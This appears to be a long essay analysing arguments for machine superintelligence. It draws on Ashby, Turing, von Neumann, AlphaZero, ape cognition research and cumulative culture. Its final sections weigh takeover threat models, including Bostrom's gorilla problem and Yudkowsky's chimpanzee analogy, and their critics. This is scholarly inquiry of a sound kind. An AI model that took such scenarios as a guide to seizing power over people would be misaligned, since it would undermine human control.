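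Ashby thought the most serious objection was the time a search would take. If a problem has 1,000 parts and each can take 100 values, there are 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations, and no computer could try them all. If the machine can settle each part separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take just over a day at one per second. Real problems lie between these extremes. He thought that many of them, including those of economics, break up into nearly independent parts, or at least vary smoothly enough that a small change to a good answer usually gives another fairly good one. He thought chess was an unrepresentative test, because moving one piece by one square can turn a won position into a lost one.

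### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machine she knew gave her no evidence of originality, but that she had not proved that no machine could be original. Some people restate her objection as the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. Others say that a machine can never surprise people. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. That reply is weaker than it looks, because a person who miscalculates will be surprised even by a bad machine.

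Turing gives a better answer in his discussion of learning machines. He wrote that the programmer of an ordinary program aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment of the computation, while the teacher of a child machine has no such picture. He therefore thought it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. The teacher may order the machine to learn without knowing how to order the steps by which it will later act.

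Turing, like Ashby, relied on trial and selection for improvement, since the teacher's ignorance does not make the pupil any better than the teacher. He compared the child machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He also recommended including a random element, because a methodical search may have to work through a huge region without solutions before it reaches one that has some. The process can work without understanding, but Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

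Turing also asked whether a machine could develop ideas it had not been given. He compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. The idea might have a brief effect and die away, as the neutron's disturbance does if the pile is too small. In a pile above the critical size, each neutron sets off more than one other and the disturbance keeps growing. He thought that most human minds were below the critical size and that a few were above it, producing a whole theory from a single suggestion. He could not prove that a machine could be above it too.

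### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann had used a similar image about machines that build machines a few months earlier, in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Their exact wording is uncertain because the recording is lost, and the editor, Arthur Burks, had to reconstruct the text from listeners' notes and a typescript full of gaps.

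In the fifth lecture, von Neumann set out two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that complication always declines from maker to product. Yet living things have descended from much simpler ones. He concluded that machines below a critical size can make only simpler machines, while above that size construction "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine making others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions but admitted that he had no good estimate.

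To show that complication need not decline when one machine builds another, John von Neumann described a machine with three main components. A constructor builds any machine from a coded description of it, using parts floating nearby. A copier duplicates descriptions. A controller has the copier make two copies of a description, has the constructor build from one, and attaches the other to the finished product. If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller, the product is another machine of the same kind, carrying its own description.

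The description can also include a device that the parent lacks. The offspring then has more working parts than its parent, and it passes the device on to its own offspring. If the description of this device changes at random, later generations inherit the changed version. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

This design refutes the belief that a machine can never build one with more parts than itself, but it gives less support to the word "explosive". Von Neumann pointed out that a description of a machine is, on any reasonable view, as complex as the machine. By that standard, a parent that carries a description of the extra device is already as complex as its offspring, and any further gain must come from a change to the description. He also said his claims would remain vague until someone defined complication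 correctly. In a later manuscript, included by Burks in the same book, he promised to show that a machine could build any other machine from a description and could reproduce itself. He said the question of whether machines could progress from simpler to more complicated types needed a clearer formulation first.

In a 2000 paper on von Neumann and the growth of complexity, the artificial life researcher Barry McMullin argued that commentators had paid too much attention to self-reproduction. On his reading, the real problem was the growth of complexity, and von Neumann solved it in principle. Von Neumann had shown that heritable changes can connect a family of machines ranging from simple to arbitrarily complicated, so a simple machine can have complicated descendants. It doesn't follow that any line of machines will grow more complicated, since von Neumann himself expected most random changes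 to be lethal and included nothing to favour the useful ones.

### The limit on description length

In the 1960s, mathematicians found an exact version of the idea that a product cannot contain more than its maker put in. They measured the information in an object by the length, in bits, of its shortest complete description, now called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. For anything that a computer program produces,

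K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + a small overhead.

The proof is that the program and the input, together with an instruction to run the program on the input, describe the output. The overhead covers that instruction and a marker separating the program from the input.

Random numbers from outside count as input, so Ashby's machine stays within the limit, as do von Neumann's machines when chance alters their descriptions. Without input, later machines in a series can hardly have longer descriptions than the first. This is because the thousandth machine can be described by describing the first and saying how many steps to run, and the number 1,000 takes up only about ten bits.

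This is not a severe restriction, because greater skill does not require a longer description. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost always needs a description of about 1,000 bits, yet it involves no skill. Perfect chess has a very short description. A competent programmer could write, in a few pages, a program that finds the best move in any position by working backwards from every possible ending. Nobody can run it to the end, because there are around 10 to the power of 44 legal positions, but the inequality does not take running time into account.

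### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how much skill a computer can gain from a short description in a practical amount of time. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, a neural network with random weights, a search procedure and a training method, but no human games or advice about what makes a position good. It began by playing almost at random and improved through the cycle of self-play and training that Leela Chess Zero later copied. The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone. DeepMind reported that the program played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors.

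AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, which judged positions by rules that people had written. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It won mainly because it was better at judging which continuations to explore and how good the resulting positions were, and no person had supplied those judgements.

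The match does not exactly meet Ashby's condition, because AlphaZero still examined far more positions than any human designer could. Later networks of the same type come closer, since they play at about grandmaster strength even when they choose moves without searching, although research on Leela Chess Zero suggests that the network does some looking ahead internally.

None of this breaks the limit on description length. The finished network has millions of weights, but in principle a short description could reproduce them all: the code, the rules, and the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best. AlphaZero's designers knew the rules but not what followed from them, and the computer worked out some of it. Lovelace's remark is literally true of AlphaZero, because its designers knew how to order it to learn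 chess, even though they did not know how to order it to play as it does.

Chess is a favourable case because its rules contain everything there is to know about the game. A computer with no access to the outside world could master chess from them, but it could not find out which of two untested drugs cures a disease, however long it ran. Ashby's rule does constrain the machine on questions like that, because the machine must get its information from experiments or from people who have done them.

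A machine can test many designs by running them on a computer. The search behind DiscoRL did this and found learning rules that matched or beat the best that people had written. It outdid its makers at one small part of designing machines, though people chose the games and the measure of success. AlphaZero, by contrast, cannot design its own replacement. Whether such improvements can continue indefinitely depends partly on how a machine can tell a better design from a worse one when there are no fixed rules for judging them.

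A machine's superiority also does not determine whether people can understand it. The code and rules needed to reproduce AlphaZero's network fit in a small file, and a programmer can read the whole file without learning why the network rates one move above another. Yet four grandmasters improved by studying ideas that researchers had extracted from that network, so people can learn from a machine that outdoes everyone who made it.

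## Why humans prevail over other primates

According to premise 1, humans prevail over other primates because they are more intelligent, and the other primates cannot comprehend how humans do it. Humans clearly do prevail. More than eight billion people are alive, compared with at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do to their forests. The explanation is harder to test, because "humans" can mean one person or a whole society with thousands of years of accumulated techniques.

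### Apes and small children

Adults bring years of schooling to any test, so researchers comparing individual minds often use children too young to read. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call et al., 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up in close contact with people. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward while an experimenter moved it, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a problem.

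If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about the same margin on both kinds of task. They did not, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
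| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and perceptions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans have a specialised talent for learning from others and communicating with them. On this view, human adults are better than apes at mathematics or engineering mainly because that talent let them learn what others in their society already knew.

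But both averages depend heavily on single tasks. The stick task consisted of one trial, in which 74% of the chimpanzees and only 23% of the children succeeded. The children did better than the chimpanzees on the other three causality tasks, one of which was to locate a reward by the noise it made. Without the stick task, the children would have averaged 73% on the physical tasks and the chimpanzees 67%. Copying a solution, which was tested in only three trials, accounts for about two thirds of the gap on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues allowed that the distinctively human ability might be a grasp of unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

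The children's age also matters. Wobber et al. (2014) gave a similar set of tasks to chimpanzees, bonobos and children aged two to four. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on the physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead on these too, while the apes had stayed at about the same level. This fits the idea that children use social learning to build their other abilities, but it would also fit a general intelligence that takes longer to develop in humans.

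Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes in such studies differ in much more than species. The children came from families who had been pointing things out to them since birth, and a parent stayed with them during the test. The apes lived in institutions and took the test in a cage. In the 2007 comparison, every ape was older than the children, and some were 21. Leavens and colleagues also revisited an older study in which children had beaten apes at finding hidden objects from a pointing gesture. Two of its apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings, and they did about as well as the children.

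Later experiments answered some of these objections. Kalan and Tennie (2026) report in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* that apes still showed no clear sign of copying actions when the demonstrator was a trained ape instead of a human, and that children still copied when researchers tested them behind bars. Tennie ran several of these experiments, but Christophe Boesch, for years a leading critic of tests on captive apes, also came to accept that captive apes seem to lack some kinds of social learning. Upbringing therefore probably explains much of the difference in understanding pointing, but less of the difference in copying.

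The tests may also be too coarse to measure intelligence well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the 2007 tasks had results largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. If ravens, baboons and chimpanzees all get similar scores, then the fact that toddlers and chimpanzees score alike on the physical tasks does not prove that their minds are alike in that respect.

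Another study gave young children problems modelled on 12 ways in which wild apes use tools, rather than tasks designed with humans in mind. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours* reports that children worked out at least 11 of the 12 without a demonstration, and that the ones apes rarely invent were also harder for the children. Small children can therefore do most of what apes do with tools, but the study does not show how much further a child could get alone.

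### Ayumu's memory

In one well-known experiment, a chimpanzee seemed to beat people outright. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* describes how Inoue and Matsuzawa, in Kyoto, taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In a harder version of the task, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A player who guessed would succeed about once in 120 attempts.

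A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and none came close to his score at 210 milliseconds. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's ability to the detailed visual memory that some children have and later lose.

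The students had played a single session of 50 trials, while each chimpanzee had played ten such sessions, after long training on easier versions. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) reports that two trained students did substantially better than he had. These corrections attracted less attention than the original videos. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, the blogger Jason Collins explains that he conceded victory to the chimpanzee in a 2012 post and learned only much later that trained people had already caught up.

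The primatologist Frans de Waal thought the sceptics had missed the point. He writes in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* that Ayumu went on to remember nine numerals with 80% accuracy, which no human had managed, and beat a British memory champion. He also quotes Matsuzawa's dismay that researchers had practised to match a chimpanzee at "one thing" it did better. But it is fair to control for practice. Leavens and colleagues found the same fault of unequal experience in the tests of pointing, though there it favoured the children and here it favoured the ape.

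Even a clear win for Ayumu would not mean that chimpanzees can generally hold more in mind than humans. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed a wide range of experiments on working memory, the ability to keep several items in mind while using them. They estimate that chimpanzees can handle about two items, give or take one, which would put them level with a child of four or five. The traditional figure for adult humans is seven, give or take two, but other psychologists put it nearer four, so the size of the gap depends partly on how they count. A difference of a few items matters when a task has several steps, because someone who can keep only two things in mind will struggle to make a tool for making another tool.

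Chimpanzees have also done well at a simple game of strategy. Two players each chose left or right without seeing the other's choice. One won if the choices matched and the other if they differed. The game has an equilibrium, a way of mixing the two choices that gives the opponent no pattern to exploit. Scientific American's *Chimps Outplay Humans in Brain Games* reports that pairs of chimpanzees came closer to this equilibrium than pairs of people did. The article suggests that humans may have given up some memory and strategic skill in exchange for language. This explanation is a guess, but the result counts against the idea that humans do better at every mental task.

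### Counting neurons

The human brain is about three times as heavy as a great ape's. Biologists could only guess how many more neurons it has until the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. An adult human has about 86 billion neurons and a gorilla about 30 billion, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*.

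In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rat's brain would have to be enormous to hold 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Primate neurons stay small even in larger brains. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected proportion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in reasoning and planning. They conclude that it is a remarkably large primate brain but otherwise ordinary.

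The total number of neurons alone does not explain intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Humans have far more cortical neurons than elephants or chimpanzees. Estimates for humans run from about 16 to 20 billion, and a common estimate for chimpanzees is 6 billion.

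Some anatomists think the human brain also differs in its proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that the prefrontal cortex, the part most closely linked with planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. A later count by Herculano-Houzel's group found that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The earlier percentages measure area rather than neurons, and researchers also disagree about where the prefrontal cortex begins.

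If the human brain is mostly a scaled-up version of an ape's, humans have about three times as much of the same material. That could still produce a large change in ability if there is a threshold, like the critical size of Turing's atomic pile. But we cannot tell from neuron counts whether there is one, or why humans with the same brains have had much more power at some times than at others.

### What people learn from each other

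In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek, in the interior of Australia. The Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional preparation removes most of the enzyme. The explorers made the cakes too, but apparently didn't follow every step. They ate nardoo daily and grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

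The anthropologist Joseph Henrich retells this and similar disasters in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. The explorers had normal human brains and a strong motive to solve the problem, but they had only weeks to do it, while the local people had inherited what their ancestors learned over thousands of years. Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, which builds up over generations because people copy the skilled and successful members of their group. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this idea to 1714, when the philosopher Bernard Mandeville attributed human achievements to time and collective effort more than to individual genius.

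In Henrich's theory, people can benefit from a technique without understanding it. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who skip the longer procedure can poison themselves over years. A cook who experimented to save time would see no harm and might drop the steps that prevent this. She does better to copy the whole procedure, even if she doesn't know why it works. The students in Lille similarly improved the rolling wheel without understanding why their changes worked.

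Culture may also explain humans' large brains. Henrich argues that cooking and other food preparation did some of the work of digestion, so humans could manage with smaller guts and use more energy for their brains. Larger brains could store more culture, which in turn favoured even larger brains. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares this account with a rival one, in which brains grew because individuals had to outwit each other. Either runaway process could have roughly tripled brain size in a few million years.

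Orangutans are a small test of the link between social life and intelligence. Sumatran orangutans spend more time together in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have had more chances to learn from one another. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. If selection for social learning also improves individual problem solving, then intelligence and culture partly overlap as explanations.

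### The Tasmanian case

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. The archaeological record suggests that they once made bone tools and ate fish but had stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago. When Europeans met them, there were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians, and they had one of the simplest sets of tools on record. Mainland Australians had all the same kinds of tools and many more.

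In 2004, Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to keep its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most learners fall short, but a few happen to do better than their model. The average skill then changes in each generation by

change in skill = β(ln N + 0.577) − α,

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical attempt falls short, and β measures how widely the results vary. More learners mean a better chance that somebody does exceptionally well and gives the next generation a better model to copy. Suppose β is 1. A skill with an α of 8 holds steady with about 1,700 learners, but one with an α of 9 needs about 4,500. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep improving the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one, without any change in the people themselves.

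Many archaeologists disagree. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more fat for less work, and people who move often and have fairly dependable food have little use for many specialised tools. Dwight Read compared hunter-gatherer societies and found that the complexity of their tools depended on conditions such as the length of the growing season, and that population size made no clear difference. But in 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that, among ten Pacific island societies, those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones.

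Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticized the population theory as a whole in 2016. They questioned whether learners can find and copy the best person in a whole population, and argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence did not support the theory. Henrich and others replied that the theory depends on how many people share information, which a headcount measures badly. This version of the theory is more plausible but harder to test, because nobody recorded who learned from whom in ancient Tasmania.

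Premise 1 does not depend on who is right about population size. On either account, technology became simpler in some respects while brains stayed the same, so one cannot infer a people's intelligence from its tools.

### Animals that learn what they do not invent

If cumulative culture explains human success, chimpanzees should lack it or have much less of it. They do have traditions. Primatologists have found that chimpanzee groups differ in their tools and customs in ways that genes and surroundings do not fully explain, and Kalan and Tennie regard it as settled that all great apes have cultures. But some researchers thought that apes could learn from each other only what they could have worked out alone. Such traditions would spread useful habits but could never build up to anything difficult.

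Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged this view. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all. To get food from it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months, although they had everything they needed. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

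*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a box containing sugar. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push one tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push another. Untrained bees never solved it, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. About a third of the bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

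In both experiments, a human supplied the invention. The experiments show that these animals can pass on a difficult skill once one of them has it, but not that a group would invent it without help. They also do not show that chimpanzees can learn every skill this way. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, a 2023 paper, describes four chimpanzees that failed to learn to make stone flakes even after full demonstrations. The sample is small, but flaking stone was one of the first technologies of human ancestors.

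*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) concludes that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is special to humans. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex over time, and that chimpanzees have used tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years. Animal traditions seem to develop for a while and then stop, but Morgan told SciTechDaily that human culture "never has to stop, it just keeps going." He suspects that other animals are limited in how they think, for example by difficulty imagining a long sequence of actions or setting a smaller goal on the way to a larger one.

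The proposal fits what chimpanzees do. They have used stones to crack nuts for thousands of years, but nobody has seen them shape one stone with another to make a better hammer. It is less clear whether human culture has no limit. It has kept growing so far, but its fastest growth began only a few centuries ago.

### 300,000 years

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and come from people whose brains were already as large as ours. The skull continued to change shape, reaching its present roundness sometime between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and the first cities and writing appeared more than 5,000 years ago. Humans therefore lived without farms for about 96% of their history and without writing for about 98%. Just before farming began, the world population was probably only a few million. It has since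 grown more than a thousandfold, with no matching change in the brain.

Some genes have changed since then, including the ones that let many adults digest milk. But the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians separated from those of Europeans long before anyone farmed, and children of both groups learn to read and do algebra when they have the same schooling. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had brains capable of this tens of thousands of years before writing was invented.

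Early humans were already more powerful than apes. By about 50,000 years ago, people had crossed open sea to reach Australia, and they later settled the Arctic, while chimpanzees have never spread beyond tropical Africa. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, though scientists disagree about how much a changing climate contributed. Hunter-gatherers also had far more culture than any ape, so their early success doesn't show how much was due to their brains and how much to culture. But the later and much larger growth in human power must have come mainly from knowledge, larger populations and organisation, because brains had stopped changing much.

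### The capacity for culture

Someone who defends premise 1 can accept all this and ask why only humans have such a culture. Chimpanzees have long been exposed to human knowledge and have taken up little of it. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, Donald. During the nine months she lived with them, she was at first ahead of him on many tests, including obeying spoken requests, but she never learned to speak. Keith and Catherine Hayes later spent years trying to teach a chimpanzee called Viki to talk, and she learned about four words. Speech was an unfair test, given a chimpanzee's mouth and throat, and later apes learned many signs and symbols. But no ape raised by people has gone on to read a manual or add to human technology, as many children do, though they start with no more knowledge than Gua had.

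Apes raised in human homes, such as Chantek and Erika, thus gain some human abilities, but not the ones that matter most for technology. The remaining difference must come from biology, and it is reasonable to call it cognitive because it affects what an individual can learn.

The human advantage need not come from a difference in general intelligence. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a proposal that it begins with how babies move. A young chimpanzee can soon go off and explore by itself. A human baby is just as curious but can't go anywhere for months, so it watches the people who care for it, and the habit of learning from others stays with it for life. If this is right, part of the human advantage began with what babies pay attention to, and a species could in principle be excellent at solving problems alone and still have little culture. Language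 probably matters at least as much, because it lets people describe things that are not present and explain the reason for a step, which a learner who can only watch has to guess.

The defence therefore succeeds, but it changes the premise. Humans prevail because their minds differ from those of other primates, mainly in ways that let them learn from each other and keep what they learn. This difference made their present power possible but did not produce it directly. A person alone in a forest, with no tools and nothing learned from others, would have little advantage over a chimpanzee and would be much weaker. Calling humans "more intelligent" is accurate if the term includes the ability to take part in a culture that keeps growing, but misleading if it suggests that each human beats each chimpanzee by reasoning better about the immediate problem.

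The claim about comprehension also needs qualifying. No chimpanzee can explain how people make wire or why they clear forests. Yet at Bossou in Guinea, researchers have watched male chimpanzees shake and break the wire snares that villagers set for other animals, sometimes disabling them without getting caught. By the definition used here, these chimpanzees comprehend the snares a little, since they seem to know that a snare is dangerous and how to make it harmless. The villagers don't need to know how to smelt the metal in the wire. They can buy the wire and learn a better knot from someone who learned it from someone else, while the chimpanzees at Bossou have no way to describe their method to chimpanzees in another forest.

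## The inference from primates to machines and its critics

According to premise 2, a machine could exceed humans in the same way that humans exceed other primates. Most people who use this comparison state it in a sentence or two and trust the reader to see the resemblance. But humans prevail over apes largely because of what they learn from each other, so it is not obvious what a machine would need more of to prevail over humans.

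### Statements of the analogy

Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, answered that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He argued that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen if they tried something. He thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans.

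Warwick (1997), a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, applied the comparison to who rules the earth in *Come in humans, your time is up*. Many animals are stronger or faster than people, he wrote, but "what puts us in a dominant position is our intelligence". He argued that machines will become more intelligent than people and so take over the dominant position. Yet in the same article he thought that if a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power came into the world, people could probably sink it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly, which is a counterexample to his argument.

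He later told the interviewer Roy Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*, that human dominance comes from intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". Adding power deals with the case of the drowned superhuman, but it also removes most of the argument. Anything both more intelligent and more powerful than people would obviously have the upper hand, but he still needs to show that the intelligence would bring the power.

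The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with gorillas. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of his book, humans owe their position to "cleverer brains", and the gorillas' future now depends more on what people decide than on anything the gorillas do. Humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. According to a Cato Institute review of his book *Human Compatible*, he says the gorilla's ancestors created the human lineage "accidentally, to be sure". The Taipei Times (2024) contrasts this with people, who are building their possible superiors on purpose.

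Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees throughout *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. François Chollet is the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used program for building neural networks. He had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. In response to many of Chollet's arguments, he asked why, if they proved that no machine could be much more capable than people, they didn't also prove that people couldn't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

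### Three claims in one comparison

These writers use the same comparison to support different claims. Some argue that a machine could decide what happens to people, as people decide what happens to the gorillas' forests. Others argue that people could not follow the machine's methods, just as a chimpanzee cannot follow what goes on in a factory. The comparison can also suggest a claim about design, that a less intelligent creature can give rise to a more intelligent one, which can then do the same.

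Claims about power, comprehension and design can each be true without the others. A virus can kill millions of people without understanding anything, and meteorologists understand hurricanes fairly well but cannot stop them. Bostrom's sentence about gorillas concerns only power, while the argument that machines will design ever less comprehensible machines depends on comprehension and design. Someone who agrees that the fate of gorillas depends on humans has therefore accepted very little of that argument.

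In his most detailed illustration of comprehension, Yudkowsky imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. It then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. A person who did not know that pressure affects temperature could not tell from the design that the machine would cool a house. He writes that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees.

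The gap in understanding between people in 1517 and people in 2017 opened while human brains stayed the same. Someone from 1517 could close much of it in an afternoon with a bicycle pump, which gets hot as it compresses air. No lesson could teach a chimpanzee as much. The example shows that a strategy can baffle people who lack one piece of knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that a machine's strategies would be beyond human understanding in principle.

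### Chimpanzees and leopards

In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about the dangers of AI, the user gjm found the chimpanzee comparison compelling but objected that it is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't remake the forest to suit themselves. gjm knew of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a place controls it or wipes out the less intelligent animals that threaten it.

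The human case therefore looks to gjm more like a threshold than a rule that the smarter animal wins. An animal above the threshold beats every animal below it, but differences between animals on the same side matter little. There may be a second threshold between people and machines, but gjm had seen nothing that would justify, say, 90% confidence in one.

People who replied to the post mostly accepted the divide and tried to say where it lies. One placed it at making better weapons than those other animals grow, another at shelter and stored food, and several at passing knowledge through large groups. One of them conceded that nobody knows where the next threshold would be, or whether humans are close to it.

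Another reply was that intelligence does not always win contests. Chess and Go encourage the assumption that it does, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and both die if neither swerves. A driver who has visibly made it impossible to swerve will beat a rational opponent, whose best response is then to get out of the way. Stubbornness can therefore win such games, and it takes little intelligence. Biologists use a version of this game to explain why a stag will often yield to a rival without a fight.

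Humans have not mastered every less intelligent species. They have failed to get rid of rats, and mosquitoes still spread the malaria that kills about 600,000 people a year. These failures count against any general law that intelligence brings control, but they are not very reassuring. Rats and mosquitoes survive because they are small and numerous and breed fast. Gorillas are large, breed slowly and need land that people want, and humans resemble gorillas in all these respects.

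### Steps that happen only once

Vinding also thinks that humans crossed a divide, and argues that nobody can cross it again. Humans have a symbolic language that can describe the history of life or the limits of space travel, and a technology that each generation builds on. He holds that chimpanzees have neither, so the difference is a step from zero to one, and a more intelligent being could only go further in the same direction. Astronomers already predict the positions of the planets very accurately, and a better mind could make the predictions slightly more accurate. Biologists can discover evolution only once. Machines could harvest more energy or store more information than people do, but people already increase both every year without help from a new species.

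Vinding adds that both steps depended as much on culture as on biology. A better brain in one machine would not by itself repeat what took whole societies thousands of years.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a post on the same website, reaches a similar conclusion from a thought experiment. Suppose that only humans can use complex language, and that they are otherwise only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. This would roughly fit what people observe, because exchanging ideas and building up knowledge over generations is a huge advantage in itself. The gap between humans and apes would then be a poor guide to how much intelligence a mind can have. Machines might end up as "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", considerably more intelligent than people without being incomprehensible.

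The word "zero" is too strong, since chimpanzees have traditions and can pass on skills. More importantly, Vinding lists the steps as someone who has already taken them. A creature without language could not have named language as the next step, so people's inability to name a further step is weak evidence that there isn't one. The planets are also an unusually favourable example. Nobody can predict when an earthquake will strike, and biologists often can't say what a change to a gene will do to an animal. These fields leave much more room to improve on human science than astronomy does.

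Premise 2 is only that a machine *could* exceed humans as humans exceed chimpanzees, and Vinding's argument does not rule that out. But it does shift the burden of proof to those who expect a gap of that kind, rather than merely a large one. They should have a reason to expect another step like language, and the fact that the first step happened is not such a reason.

### Copying, speed and breadth

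Some people agree that culture was the decisive step but argue that machines would be far better at it. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* points out how hard it is for an outstanding expert to bring even one student up to the same level. A machine could copy itself, and two machines might even merge what they know. Speech may be a primitive way to pass on knowledge. Evolution had no need to perfect it, since humans would have begun to take over the world as soon as their abilities were barely good enough.

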